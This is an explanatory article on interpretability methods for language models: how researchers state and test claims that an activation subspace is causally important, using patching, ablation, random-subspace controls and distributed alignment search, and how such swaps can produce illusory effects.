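# How to state and test claims that an activation subspace is causally important

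## Activations, subspaces and interventions

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal calculations. They often report that a subspace of the network's activations, which is part of its internal state, is causally important, meaning that changing it changes the network's behaviour. Such findings matter because behaviour alone usually fits several explanations. As Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues observe in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2026), a language model that refuses a request may be responding to something like a concept of toxicity, or merely to the mention of a demographic group. The first would be much more likely to generalise safely. To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine the model's activations and intervene on them.

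### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. An *activation* is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer and one token position for a given input. Activations change with the input, while the model's weights, which are set during training, stay the same. Each entry in the vector is a *neuron*. The *site* of an experiment is the layer and the token position or positions at which it intervenes.

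Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts with a vector that represents the token, and each layer adds its output to that vector and passes the sum to the next layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector has hundreds of dimensions, or entries, in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can use different parts of it. Attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, often work with only 64 or 128 dimensions each, and what one component writes stays in place unless a later one removes it. It therefore makes sense to ask about part of an activation.

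If an experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream at layer 10, layers 11 onwards apply non-linear functions to the altered inputs, so the change at the end of the network is not a simple function of the added vector. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this point against researchers who treat the additive architecture itself as a justification for their methods. To find the effect of an edit, one has to make it, run the rest of the network and measure the output.

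### Splitting a vector in two

Three numbers can be drawn as an arrow in three-dimensional space. The arrows (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) point the same way, so they share a *direction*, although the second is twice as long. A *subspace* is the set of all linear combinations of some directions, meaning everything you can reach by multiplying them by positive or negative numbers and adding the results. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two independent directions give a plane. The *rank* of a subspace is its number of independent directions, so the two arrows above span a subspace of rank one. A subspace is *low-rank* when it has far fewer dimensions than the activation space, by some stated measure.

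*Orthogonal projection* splits any vector into a part inside a subspace and a part at right angles to it. Take the activation h = (7, 1, 2) and the plane spanned by

q₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and q₂ = (0, 0, 1).

Both arrows have length one and they are perpendicular to each other, which keeps the arithmetic short. To find how far h extends along q₁, multiply the matching entries and add them up (the *dot product*): 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 5. Along q₂ the answer is 2. The part of h inside the plane is therefore

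5q₁ + 2q₂ = (3, 4, 2),

and the part outside is whatever remains:

(7, 1, 2) − (3, 4, 2) = (4, −3, 0).

The dot product of the two parts is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) + 2 × 0 = 0, so they are perpendicular. An experimenter can now change the inside part without changing the outside part. The same method works in thousands of dimensions. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the inside part of an activation h is QQᵀh and the outside part is h − QQᵀh.

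This plane does not line up with the entries of the list. The first neuron's value of 7 is the sum of 3 from inside the plane and 4 from outside it, and you can't work out this split from the neuron's value alone.

### Reading, swapping and deleting

Suppose a model produces the activation (7, 1, 2) when it processes "The dog by the gate" and (2, 11, −1) at the same site when it processes "The dogs by the gate". A researcher suspects that the plane encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, which determines whether the model should continue with "barks" or "bark". These values are invented, but researchers do the same three things with real ones.

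A researcher can read the plane with a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression trained to recover a variable from activations. The researcher collects activations for many sentences, labels each sentence, and fits a set of weights. Suppose the fitted weights are q₁ and the cut-off is 7.5. The probe then gives 5 for "the dog" (singular) and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 11 = 10 for "the dogs" (plural). Reading tests whether the variable can be recovered from the activation.

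They can also swap. An *interchange intervention* runs the network on one input while replacing part of its activation with the value from another input. In the simplest version, *whole-state patching*, the replacement covers the entire activation at the site. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) does this with words in two contexts: it takes the vector from one context, inserts it into the run on the other, and lets all the remaining layers carry on from there. A subspace swap is more selective. The dogs' activation has the inside part 10q₁ − 1q₂ = (6, 8, −1), the dog's activation keeps its own outside part (4, −3, 0), and the sum is

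(4, −3, 0) + (6, 8, −1) = (10, 5, −1).

The network continues from this hybrid, and the researcher checks whether "bark" has become more likely than "barks". The new activation is h − QQᵀh + QQᵀs, where s is the activation from the second input. The researcher can choose Q in advance or train it, as in distributed alignment search, so that the swap produces a chosen change in the output. The swap tests whether this part of another input's activation pushes the output towards the one appropriate for that input.

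Another intervention, *ablation*, removes the part of an activation that lies in the subspace. Zero ablation turns (7, 1, 2) into (4, −3, 0). Mean ablation replaces the removed part with its average over many inputs, so if that average were (−3, −4, 1), the result would be (1, −7, 1). *DecodeShare* (2026) writes zero ablation with an adjustable strength, h − αQQᵀh, where α = 1 deletes the whole part and α = 0.5 deletes half of it, which here gives (5.5, −1, 1). Ablation tests whether the behaviour persists without this part.

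Any large enough edit to a network's activations will disrupt the network, so the effect of a swap or deletion needs to be compared with that of a control edit. The usual choice is a *matched control*, which applies the same intervention to a random subspace of equal dimension. *DecodeShare* also matches the amount of activation removed, because activations are much larger along some directions than others, and removing a large component can do harm regardless of what information it carries.

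In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) located a linear encoding of subject number in BERT, an early transformer language model. The model chose the correct verb form 91% of the time before they intervened on this encoding, and the incorrect form up to 85% of the time afterwards. Random damage would be unlikely to cause that many errors in a choice between two forms, so the intervention seems to have reversed the information the model was using.

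A probe can also decode information that the model does not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models that process strings of brackets, where a natural variable is the nesting depth at each point. A probe recovered depth reasonably well, but deleting the subspace it identified did not reduce the models' accuracy on the harder test sets, so the information was apparently unused for that task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same distinction for refusals. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal is decodable there, but an intervention is needed to show that altering those activations changes how often the model refuses under the conditions tested.

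### Why researchers look beyond single neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called *polysemanticity*. This makes neurons hard to interpret individually, even though there are finitely many and a computer can test each in turn. Mueller and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers; a researcher would struggle to tell which of these a high value indicated. Studying groups of neurons does not solve the problem, partly because n neurons form 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups and partly because a concept need not line up with any of them. There is even less reason to expect such alignment in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match, which would change every entry but leave the model's behaviour identical.

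According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, networks encode features (properties of the input such as sentiment or grammatical number) as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Matterhorn as an example. The activation representing it extends far along directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps along one for "Matterhorn" itself.

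*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. For instance, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires two dimensions. This is also a good reason to look for subspaces of more than one dimension. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that is not a direction does not contradict it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to be about a particular model, location, feature and dataset. The choice of feature can decide the result. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%.

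A network that represents features as directions can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature occurred. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent from four inputs in five, it represented four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with one another, and superposition works only because few features occur at once.

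Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k of m features are active at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store all m features and read each one with a linear probe, up to a fixed error. For fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

They also show that the direction that stores a feature can differ from the direction that reads it, which matters to anyone who takes a subspace from a probe. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 has the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3). Reading along cat's storage direction gives 5 instead of 2, because the happy feature adds 3. The probe (1, −1) is perpendicular to the happy direction, so it gives the correct value,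 5 − 3 = 2. An experimenter who deleted the probe's direction would therefore delete a different direction from the one that stores "cat".

Researchers who don't know which features to look for often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction on the list is a candidate feature, which people or another model then label based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

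### Four claims about one subspace

Consider a customer-service chatbot that answers people in whatever language they write. Its developers report that ten dimensions of the activation at one layer, out of 4,000, govern the language of the reply. (*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines actual subspaces of this sort, in a model working on mathematics problems in eleven languages.)

The existence claim is that swapping this subspace from a French customer's message into the run on a German one makes the bot reply in French more often than swapping a random ten-dimensional subspace does. The low-rank claim is that ten dimensions out of 4,000 are enough for the effect. The interpretability claim is that the subspace carries the language of the reply, and that predictions based on this label hold on new messages, including a German complaint about a hotel in Paris, where the label "France" would have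 led to a different prediction. The auditability claim is that a second team can follow the description and get the same result, or that an inspector can use the subspace to discover that the bot switches to English whenever a customer asks for a refund.

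## What a claim of causal importance has to state

A researcher who writes "this subspace drives the answer" leaves out almost everything that a second researcher would need in order to check it. Here is a complete version, about singular and plural subjects, with an invented model and invented numbers:

> The model is version 2, whose residual stream has 1,000 dimensions. The site is the output of layer 12 at the subject noun. Distributed alignment search found a 400-dimensional subspace there, using 2,000 pairs of English sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. On 500 new pairs, copying the activation in this subspace from one sentence (the source) into the run on the other shifted the log odds towards the source's verb form by 5.4 (95% interval 5.2 to 5.6). Copying the whole state at the same site shifted them by 6.0, and copying the activation in each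 of 200 random 400-dimensional subspaces shifted them by 2.4 on average (standard deviation 0.5).

The log odds of "bark" over "barks" are the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for "bark" to its probability for "barks". They are zero when the two probabilities are equal and rise as "bark" becomes more likely relative to "barks".

This version gives the model, the site, the subspace and how the team found it, the intervention, the inputs, the outcome measure, the comparison, and the effect size with its uncertainty. Leaving out any of these can change what a reader concludes.

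A claim of causal importance has to state the site of the intervention, meaning both the layer and the token positions. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on a movie review and patched in activations from a second review that differed in one adjective and one verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching every position in the layer, because later layers could still use the other word's original activations. A claim that names only "layer 2" doesn't specify which of these effects it means.

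How the subspace was found also matters. A team can take a direction from the difference between two class averages without looking at the model's output, or it can train the direction to change the output as much as possible. A direction trained this way can have a larger effect than the whole state does.

A finding may also hold only for the kind of text used to obtain it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that a sparse autoencoder found in activations from chat-formatted text. The feature did not carry over to the same model's activations on ordinary web text.

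The same experiment can give different results under different outcome measures. Suppose whole-state patching moves the log odds of "bark" from −3 to 3, while patching one subspace moves them to −0.1 and patching another moves them to 0.1. The two subspaces have nearly equal effects in log odds, but a count of changed answers scores the first as 0 and the second as a full success. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that accuracy also gives the same score to any two interventions that flip the answer, however far apart their log odds are.

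An uncertainty interval should come with a statement of what was varied to compute it. Tanyel and Ayvaz resample their test pairs and keep each pair together with its mirror (the same two sentences with their roles exchanged), so that two related results don't count as independent evidence. This kind of interval covers variation from the choice of test sentences but not variation between training runs, which requires training the subspace several times to measure.

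### Without a comparison, the claim is trivial

The claim "layer 12 contains a causally important subspace" would be true of any layer in any model whose output depends on its input, because the whole activation space counts as a subspace of itself. If an experimenter replaces the activations at every position of a layer with those from another sentence of the same length, nothing of the original sentence reaches the later layers, so the model produces exactly the output it would have produced for the other sentence. The claim is slightly more informative when it is about a single position, since replacing the whole activation there may have no effect, but the added information is about the position and not any particular subspace.

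A claim that a subspace is causally important is more informative if the whole activation space would not also satisfy it. One way to ensure this is to limit the subspace's rank, and another is to show that the subspace has a larger causal effect than a control subspace of the same size.

A low rank does not guarantee that a claim is informative, however. For a single pair of inputs, the line along the difference between their activations has one dimension and contains the entire change, so swapping that line is the same as whole-state patching. With 50 pairs, the differences span at most 50 dimensions, and swapping that span reproduces whole-state patching on all 50 pairs. Testing a 50-dimensional subspace found this way on the same pairs will give the full effect in any network with a larger activation space, whatever the network does. The test becomes informative on pairs that were not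 used to choose the subspace.

Some researchers go beyond subspaces and use a non-linear function to pick out the part of the activation to swap, which makes a good score even easier to get. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that sufficiently complex functions matched a hypothesised algorithm almost perfectly in all the models it examined, including models that could not do the task. Linear functions came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the hypothesised variable. With one of the more flexible linear maps, the gender of a subject came to control the number of the verb.

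*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing each finding statistically against a null model, a version of the network or data in which any apparent structure is due to chance. Suitable null models include shuffled labels, randomly rotated activations and networks with randomised weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study that reported signs of perspective-taking in a dead salmon to warn about testing many hypotheses at once.

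Comparison with an untrained network shows whether the method finds an effect even when the network has learned nothing. CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, reports that distributed alignment search finds causal effects even in a newly initialised network. Comparison with a random subspace of the trained network shows whether the chosen dimensions have more effect than the same number of others. The effect of intervening on the whole state gives a scale for judging the size of the subspace's effect.

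### How much a random subspace does

The expected effect of a random subspace has a simple formula. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, as before, and let w be the gradient of the outcome, which lists how fast the outcome changes with each entry of the activation. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the outcome by about w · v. This first-order approximation ignores any curvature in the network's response.

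Whole-state patching adds Δ, so its effect is w · Δ. Swapping a subspace adds only the part of Δ inside it, QQᵀΔ, so its effect is w · QQᵀΔ. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove the corresponding result for averages over many pairs, evaluating each gradient at the midpoint between the two activations.

Now pick a k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space at random, with every orientation equally likely. The average of QQᵀ over all such subspaces cannot favour any direction, so it must be some number c times the identity matrix I. The diagonal entries of QQᵀ always add up to k, and those of cI add up to cd. So c = k/d, and the expected effect is

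w · (k/d)Δ = (k/d)(w · Δ),

which is k/d times the effect of the whole state. In a plane, for instance, a random line has on average half the effect of the plane.

In the invented claim, d = 1,000 and k = 400, so a random subspace of that size should have 0.4 of the whole state's effect. The measured figure is 5.4/6.0 = 0.9, so the chosen subspace clearly has a larger effect than its size alone would predict. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the other 600 dimensions contribute 0.1, whereas 600 random dimensions would contribute 0.6.

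How clearly depends on how much random subspaces vary around 0.4. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the standard deviation for a single pair, as a fraction of the whole state's effect, is approximately

√(k(d − k)(1 + cos²θ) / d³) / cos θ

when d is large. If w and Δ point the same way, this comes to 0.02. Just before the output, on tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° between the average gradient and the average change, which would give 0.09. At 89° it would be 0.89, and a measured effect of 0.9 would be unremarkable. At that angle the whole change barely moves the outcome, because its parts push in different directions and nearly cancel, so a random selection of them can easily have a comparable effect.

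The contrast with random subspaces shrinks as k approaches d. If the dimensions outside the subspace don't push the outcome in the opposite direction, the subspace can have at most the whole state's effect, so its effect can exceed the random average by at most a fraction 1 − k/d of the whole state's effect. The table gives the figures for d = 1,000 and an angle of 79.7°, as fractions of the whole state's effect.

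| Dimensions swapped | Random average | Largest possible gap | Standard deviation of random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 990 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

At 990 dimensions, even a subspace with the full effect is only 0.01 above the average for random subspaces, which is less than the ordinary variation between them. At 1,000 dimensions, the only subspace is the whole space, so there is nothing to compare it with.

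The control is still necessary even with the formula, because real swaps can be large and the later layers are not linear, so the average over random subspaces may differ from k/d. Equal dimension is also a fairly weak match, so the control should match the size of the change too, as *DecodeShare* does for deletions.

### None of the four claims guarantees the others

An existence claim can be true even when no low-rank claim is. For example, a model might read the settings of 400 switches, followed by a question about one of them. It stores each switch as 1 or −1 in its own entry of a 1,000-entry activation, and answers a question about switch 37 by reading entry 37. The other 600 entries never affect the answer. On pairs of inputs that differ only in the switch being asked about, swapping the 400 entries has the full effect, while swapping random 400-dimensional subspaces has 0.4 of the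 effect. But no 40-dimensional subspace averages more than a tenth of the effect over all the questions, because the squared lengths of the 400 switch directions' projections onto it add up to at most 40.

A subspace can also be important and tiny without being legible. Suppose someone assigns a random number to each of 50,000 words and builds a model that adds up the numbers of the words in a text, stores the total along one direction, and accepts the text if the total is positive. Swapping the values along this direction between two texts completely swaps the model's decisions on them. People could label the direction "acceptance score", but they would still need the list of 50,000 numbers to predict the score of a new text. A second team could repeat the swap and get the same result, so the subspace passes one of the two tests of auditability.

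A subspace can also be legible but have no causal importance. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes an activation with four entries, which the next layer multiplies by the weights 1, −1, ½ and ½ and then adds up. If the first two entries both record the brightness of an image, the brightness can be read from either one, but their contributions always cancel, so swapping both entries together does not change the sum. Similarly, a probe could decode nesting depth from trained bracket-processing models that did not seem to need it.

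If the experimenter replaces only the first entry in a run on an image of brightness 3 with its value from an image of brightness 5, the cancellation fails and the output rises by 2. A line can thus have an effect even though the plane that contains it has none, which is another reason to specify the exact subspace. According to the paper, such perfect cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

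Auditability can also fail on its own. A company might correctly describe a legible, low-rank and causally important subspace of a model but keep the model's weights private, so outsiders could not check the description.

### Should researchers demand low rank or a label anyway?

There is a good case for preferring a small subspace. An explanation should be simpler than the thing it explains, and a reduction from 1,000 dimensions to 400 still leaves most of the explaining to do. A large subspace is also easier to overfit. Specifying a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k(d − k) numbers. For d = 1,000, that is 9,900 numbers when k is 10 and 240,000 when k is 400. A search that adjusts 240,000 numbers using 2,000 training pairs has a lot of freedom to fit accidents in the data.

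Labels make a claim easier to refute. Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that interpretability can serve to evaluate models only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they find that many proposed features fall short of these standards. Intervening on one feature often alters several behaviours, or alters a behaviour on one input but not on a similar one. Several features may also have the same effect, with no principled way to choose between them. Saying what a subspace carries commits researchers to predictions about its effects on untried inputs, which gives them more chances to find such problems.

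People also need labels to decide how to act. Lee, Liu and colleagues imagine a neuron in an English-to-Spanish translation model that makes the model choose the masculine article for a doctor. If every man in the training data is a doctor and every doctor is a man, the labels "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well. The label "doctor" would mean that the model infers gender from profession, a bias someone might want to remove, while "male" would be harmless. Testing the neuron on a sentence that identifies the doctor as a man or a woman can show which label is right, but an existence claim about the neuron cannot.

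An existence claim is still meaningful and testable, although the points above show why people should want more. The claim about 400 dimensions would have failed if the random subspaces had done as well, or if the effect had disappeared on the 500 new pairs. The new pairs also guard against overfitting, however many adjustable parameters there are. A rule that only low-rank findings count would exclude the correct account of the switch model. A researcher who followed that rule by reporting the best ten dimensions would be describing 2.5% of the effect.

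Requiring a label would bias the literature in another way. Joshi and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers who favour interpretable structure overlook other structure that affects the model's behaviour. It seems better to publish the existence claim with its rank and control, and to state that nobody knows what information the subspace carries. The objection from compression does hold at very high ranks, where there is little left to claim. At 900 of 1,000 dimensions, the largest possible gap is less than two standard deviations.

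### Wording that goes beyond the experiment

People can overstate even a complete claim when they repeat it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, the position paper by Joshi and colleagues that introduced the refusal example, lists the usual ways this happens, and three of them apply directly to subspaces.

*Existence and uniqueness.* An experiment can show that a subspace has an effect, but calling it "the subspace that controls verb number" implies that no other subspace does the same. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), swapping along the line through Δ has an effect of 1, the same as swapping the whole state. Swapping along the line through w, 45° away, also has an effect of 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, both lines match the effect of swapping the whole state when all pairs share one gradient direction. A search could then return either line, so it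 would be wrong to call the result "the" direction.

*Subspace and coordinates.* Any set of perpendicular axes that spans a subspace gives the same projection, and therefore the same experimental result. Evidence about a plane thus doesn't justify labeling its two axes separately without a further assumption, for example that the underlying variables are statistically independent.

A gradient at one input shows how the output responds near that input. Showing that a component matters in general requires intervening on it and averaging the effect over a stated set of inputs. An average effect of 0.9 could still mean either 0.9 on every pair, or the full effect on nine pairs in ten and none on the tenth.

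To estimate how often papers overstate their results, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods used to support them. They used three levels: association, intervention, and counterfactual (whether a particular output would have been different had an activation been different). The wording of 53.5% of the claims could be read as one or two levels stronger than the method supported.

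That figure is uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation, with human oversight. When the team gave the same claims to seven models with a fixed prompt, the share ranged from 34% to 66%, with Opus 4.5 at 42%. Part of the difficulty is vocabulary, since the annotators' codebook treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the paper's checklist for researchers treats it as a claim of association. The authors say the study measures how readers might interpret a sentence, not whether the findings are sound.

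Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for identification assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for a measured effect to answer the causal question. Activation patching, for example, usually relies on the assumption that the patch doesn't activate a pathway that is dormant in normal operation. A large effect can't confirm this assumption, because the patch could have produced the effect by activating such a pathway.

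They chose ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler algorithm) and probing, and one coder answered four questions about each:

| Question | Result in ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give its basis? | None did both; 2 made an explicit claim without a basis, 8 an implicit one |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None in a dedicated section; 6 discussed them in part, 4 not at all |
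| Does the paper test whether an assumption fails? | None fully; 3 included a partial sensitivity analysis, 7 nothing |
| Does a performance score stand in for the assumptions? | Yes in 5, partly in 3, no in 2 |

The two papers that separated scores from assumptions both set out to criticise existing methods. Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it. They also want authors to number their assumptions in the main text, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain what would change if it failed.

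Lin and Liu acknowledge that ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common the problem is in the field. There was also no second coder, and most of the ten papers were not about subspaces. The absence of a dedicated section is less striking than it sounds, because no convention required one and six papers discussed some of the assumptions elsewhere.

A follow-up in which two coders examined 30 papers also found no dedicated sections. However, the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section of the main text would be unlikely to appear. They agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect). A score replaced the assumptions in 19 or 26 papers, depending on how the disagreements were resolved.

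An existence claim needs fewer of these assumptions than most, because the experiment directly measures how the output changes when someone swaps the subspace, and the claim is only about that change. A researcher needs further assumptions to conclude that the model relies on the subspace when nobody is intervening. For the invented claim about verbs, the researcher would have to argue that the later layers process a hybrid activation, with 400 dimensions from one sentence and 600 from another, in the same way as an ordinary one.

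## Swapping a subspace between two runs

Some swaps change a model's answer by creating hybrid activations that the model never produces on its own, and researchers disagree about what to conclude from these swaps. Much of the disagreement concerns one small language task in which a model chooses between two names.

### Swapping the place of a name

The natural next word after "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. It is still "Mary" if the text begins "Then, John and Mary", but the repeated name, John, is now the first of the two names instead of the second. A model could solve the task by detecting which of these two positions holds the repeated name and then copying the name from the other position.

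If a subspace carries the position of the repeated name, swapping it from the "John and Mary" run into the "Mary and John" run should make the model answer "John". The model doesn't give that answer on either text without an intervention, so copying the other run's answer can't explain the result.

The text that supplies the activation s is called the *source*, and the text whose activation h the experimenter changes is the *base*. The new activation is the base's activation plus the part of the difference that lies in the subspace,

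h′ = h + QQᵀ(s − h),

which is the earlier swap formula with its terms regrouped. For a single direction v of length one, it becomes h′ = h + (v · s − v · h)v.

### Training the subspace

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds v automatically. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm with an intermediate variable, here the place of the repeated name. For each pair of texts, the researcher works out what the algorithm would answer if this variable took its value from the source and everything else stayed as in the base. That answer, c, is the training label.

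Gradient descent then adjusts the subspace in many small steps to make the labels more probable, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Over N pairs it minimises

−(1/N) Σ log p(c | x, h′),

where x is the base text and p is the probability that the model gives to the label after the swap. In practice the computer learns a rotation of the whole activation space, swaps the first k coordinates of the rotated activation, and rotates back. The researcher has to fix k beforehand. According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), finding the right k takes a manual search, and the paper offers a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns k as well. A successful run of ordinary DAS with k = 10 doesn't show that ten is the smallest number that works.

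Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a tiny network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and it answers "true" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. On the inputs (0, 1) the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, so the answer is "false". Copying the first input's value from a run on (1, 1) should change the answer to "true". Copying the first neuron from that run gives a sum of only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If the experimenter instead undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate from the (1, 1) run and rotates again, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, the same as on (1, 1). Their sum is 1.88, so the answer is "true".

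*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps, measured on new pairs of inputs, after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. A perfect score for every variable means that interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on two tasks: judging whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (equal or unequal), and judging whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. Despite the perfect score, the subspace labelled "this word implies that one" in the second task turned out to hold the identities of the two words.

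The score measures agreement with a hypothesis, so it needs its own baseline. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing scores 50%.

### An effect from two inert parts

DAS training favours any subspace that produces the desired answer, whatever route the effect takes through the network. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a route that they consider an *interpretability illusion*.

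It already works in two dimensions. Suppose the output depends only on the second entry of the activation, so its gradient is w = (0, 1), while only the first entry differs between the base and the source, so Δ = (1, 0). Swapping the whole state has the effect w · Δ = 0. Now swap only the line along v = (1, 1)/√2. The part of Δ on this line is

(v · Δ)v = (1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5),

and its effect on the output is w · (0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. As in the brightness example, part of the activation has an effect even though the whole has none.

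Makelov and colleagues call the first entry *causally disconnected* because it differs between the inputs but nothing downstream depends on it. The second is *dormant* because it has the same value in both runs, although changing it would change the output. Swapping either entry alone doesn't affect the output. Swapping along the diagonal does, because the difference in the first entry shifts the second to a value it has in neither run. For a line at angle α to the first axis, the effect is cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°, so the strongest illusory directions should be about half disconnected and half dormant.

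A matched control would not expose this in a large network. If w and Δ are perpendicular unit vectors in d dimensions, the effects of random lines have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/d. With 3,072 dimensions, an effect of 0.5 is more than a thousand standard deviations above the mean. This is overwhelming evidence for the existence claim, which is true, but it doesn't show that the model uses this direction to carry the feature when nobody intervenes.

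Comparison with the whole state does give a warning in this example, but it can fail too. Makelov and colleagues also describe a network that turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which is x again. The third entry looks like the carrier, and swapping it from a run on x′ changes the output to x′. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the activation

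((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output is 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. Swapping the whole state also gives x′. All three interventions would have perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

### The experiments on GPT-2

Real transformers have many disconnected directions. Besides attention heads, each layer contains an *MLP*, a small network that processes each token position separately. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the MLP expands the residual vector from 768 entries to 3,072, applies a non-linear function, and uses a matrix to reduce the result back to 768. The matrix's *null space*, the set of directions it maps to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and a change within it doesn't affect the MLP's output.

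Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how GPT-2 Small does *indirect object identification*, the task with Mary and John. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream at the last token. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 read it and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads and contributes very little.

Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in the expanded activation of that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. They mainly measured the percentage by which a swap reduces the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. At 100% the two names are equally likely on average, and above 100% the wrong name tends to be more likely, as it should be after a successful swap.

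| What they swapped | Reduction in log odds | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part inside the null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the three reading heads can use | 127.5% | 63.1% |
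| Its remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping only along the trained MLP direction nearly halves the log odds, yet swapping the entire MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction loses most of its effect without its null-space part. Its two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal lengths of 0.71 predicted by the two-dimensional case.

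The team tested whether one dimension was too few. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP activation did a little better, with a 62% reduction and 13% of answers changed. They then split each of its 100 basis vectors into its null-space part and the rest, and swapped the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. The reduction fell to 17%, because swapping the disconnected and dormant parts independently removes the link between them, just as swapping the whole plane does in two dimensions. The same operation on a 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream did not weaken its effect (190% before, 200% after).

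In another check, the team computed how a swap would change the output of a version of the MLP with random weights, and added that change to the real MLP's output. Using DAS, they found a direction with an even larger effect than before. Training cannot have put a mechanism for the task into random weights, so the effect must come from the MLP's position in the network, between components that pass information about the feature. This seems to be the paper's strongest evidence that a successful swap need not reveal something the MLP has learned.

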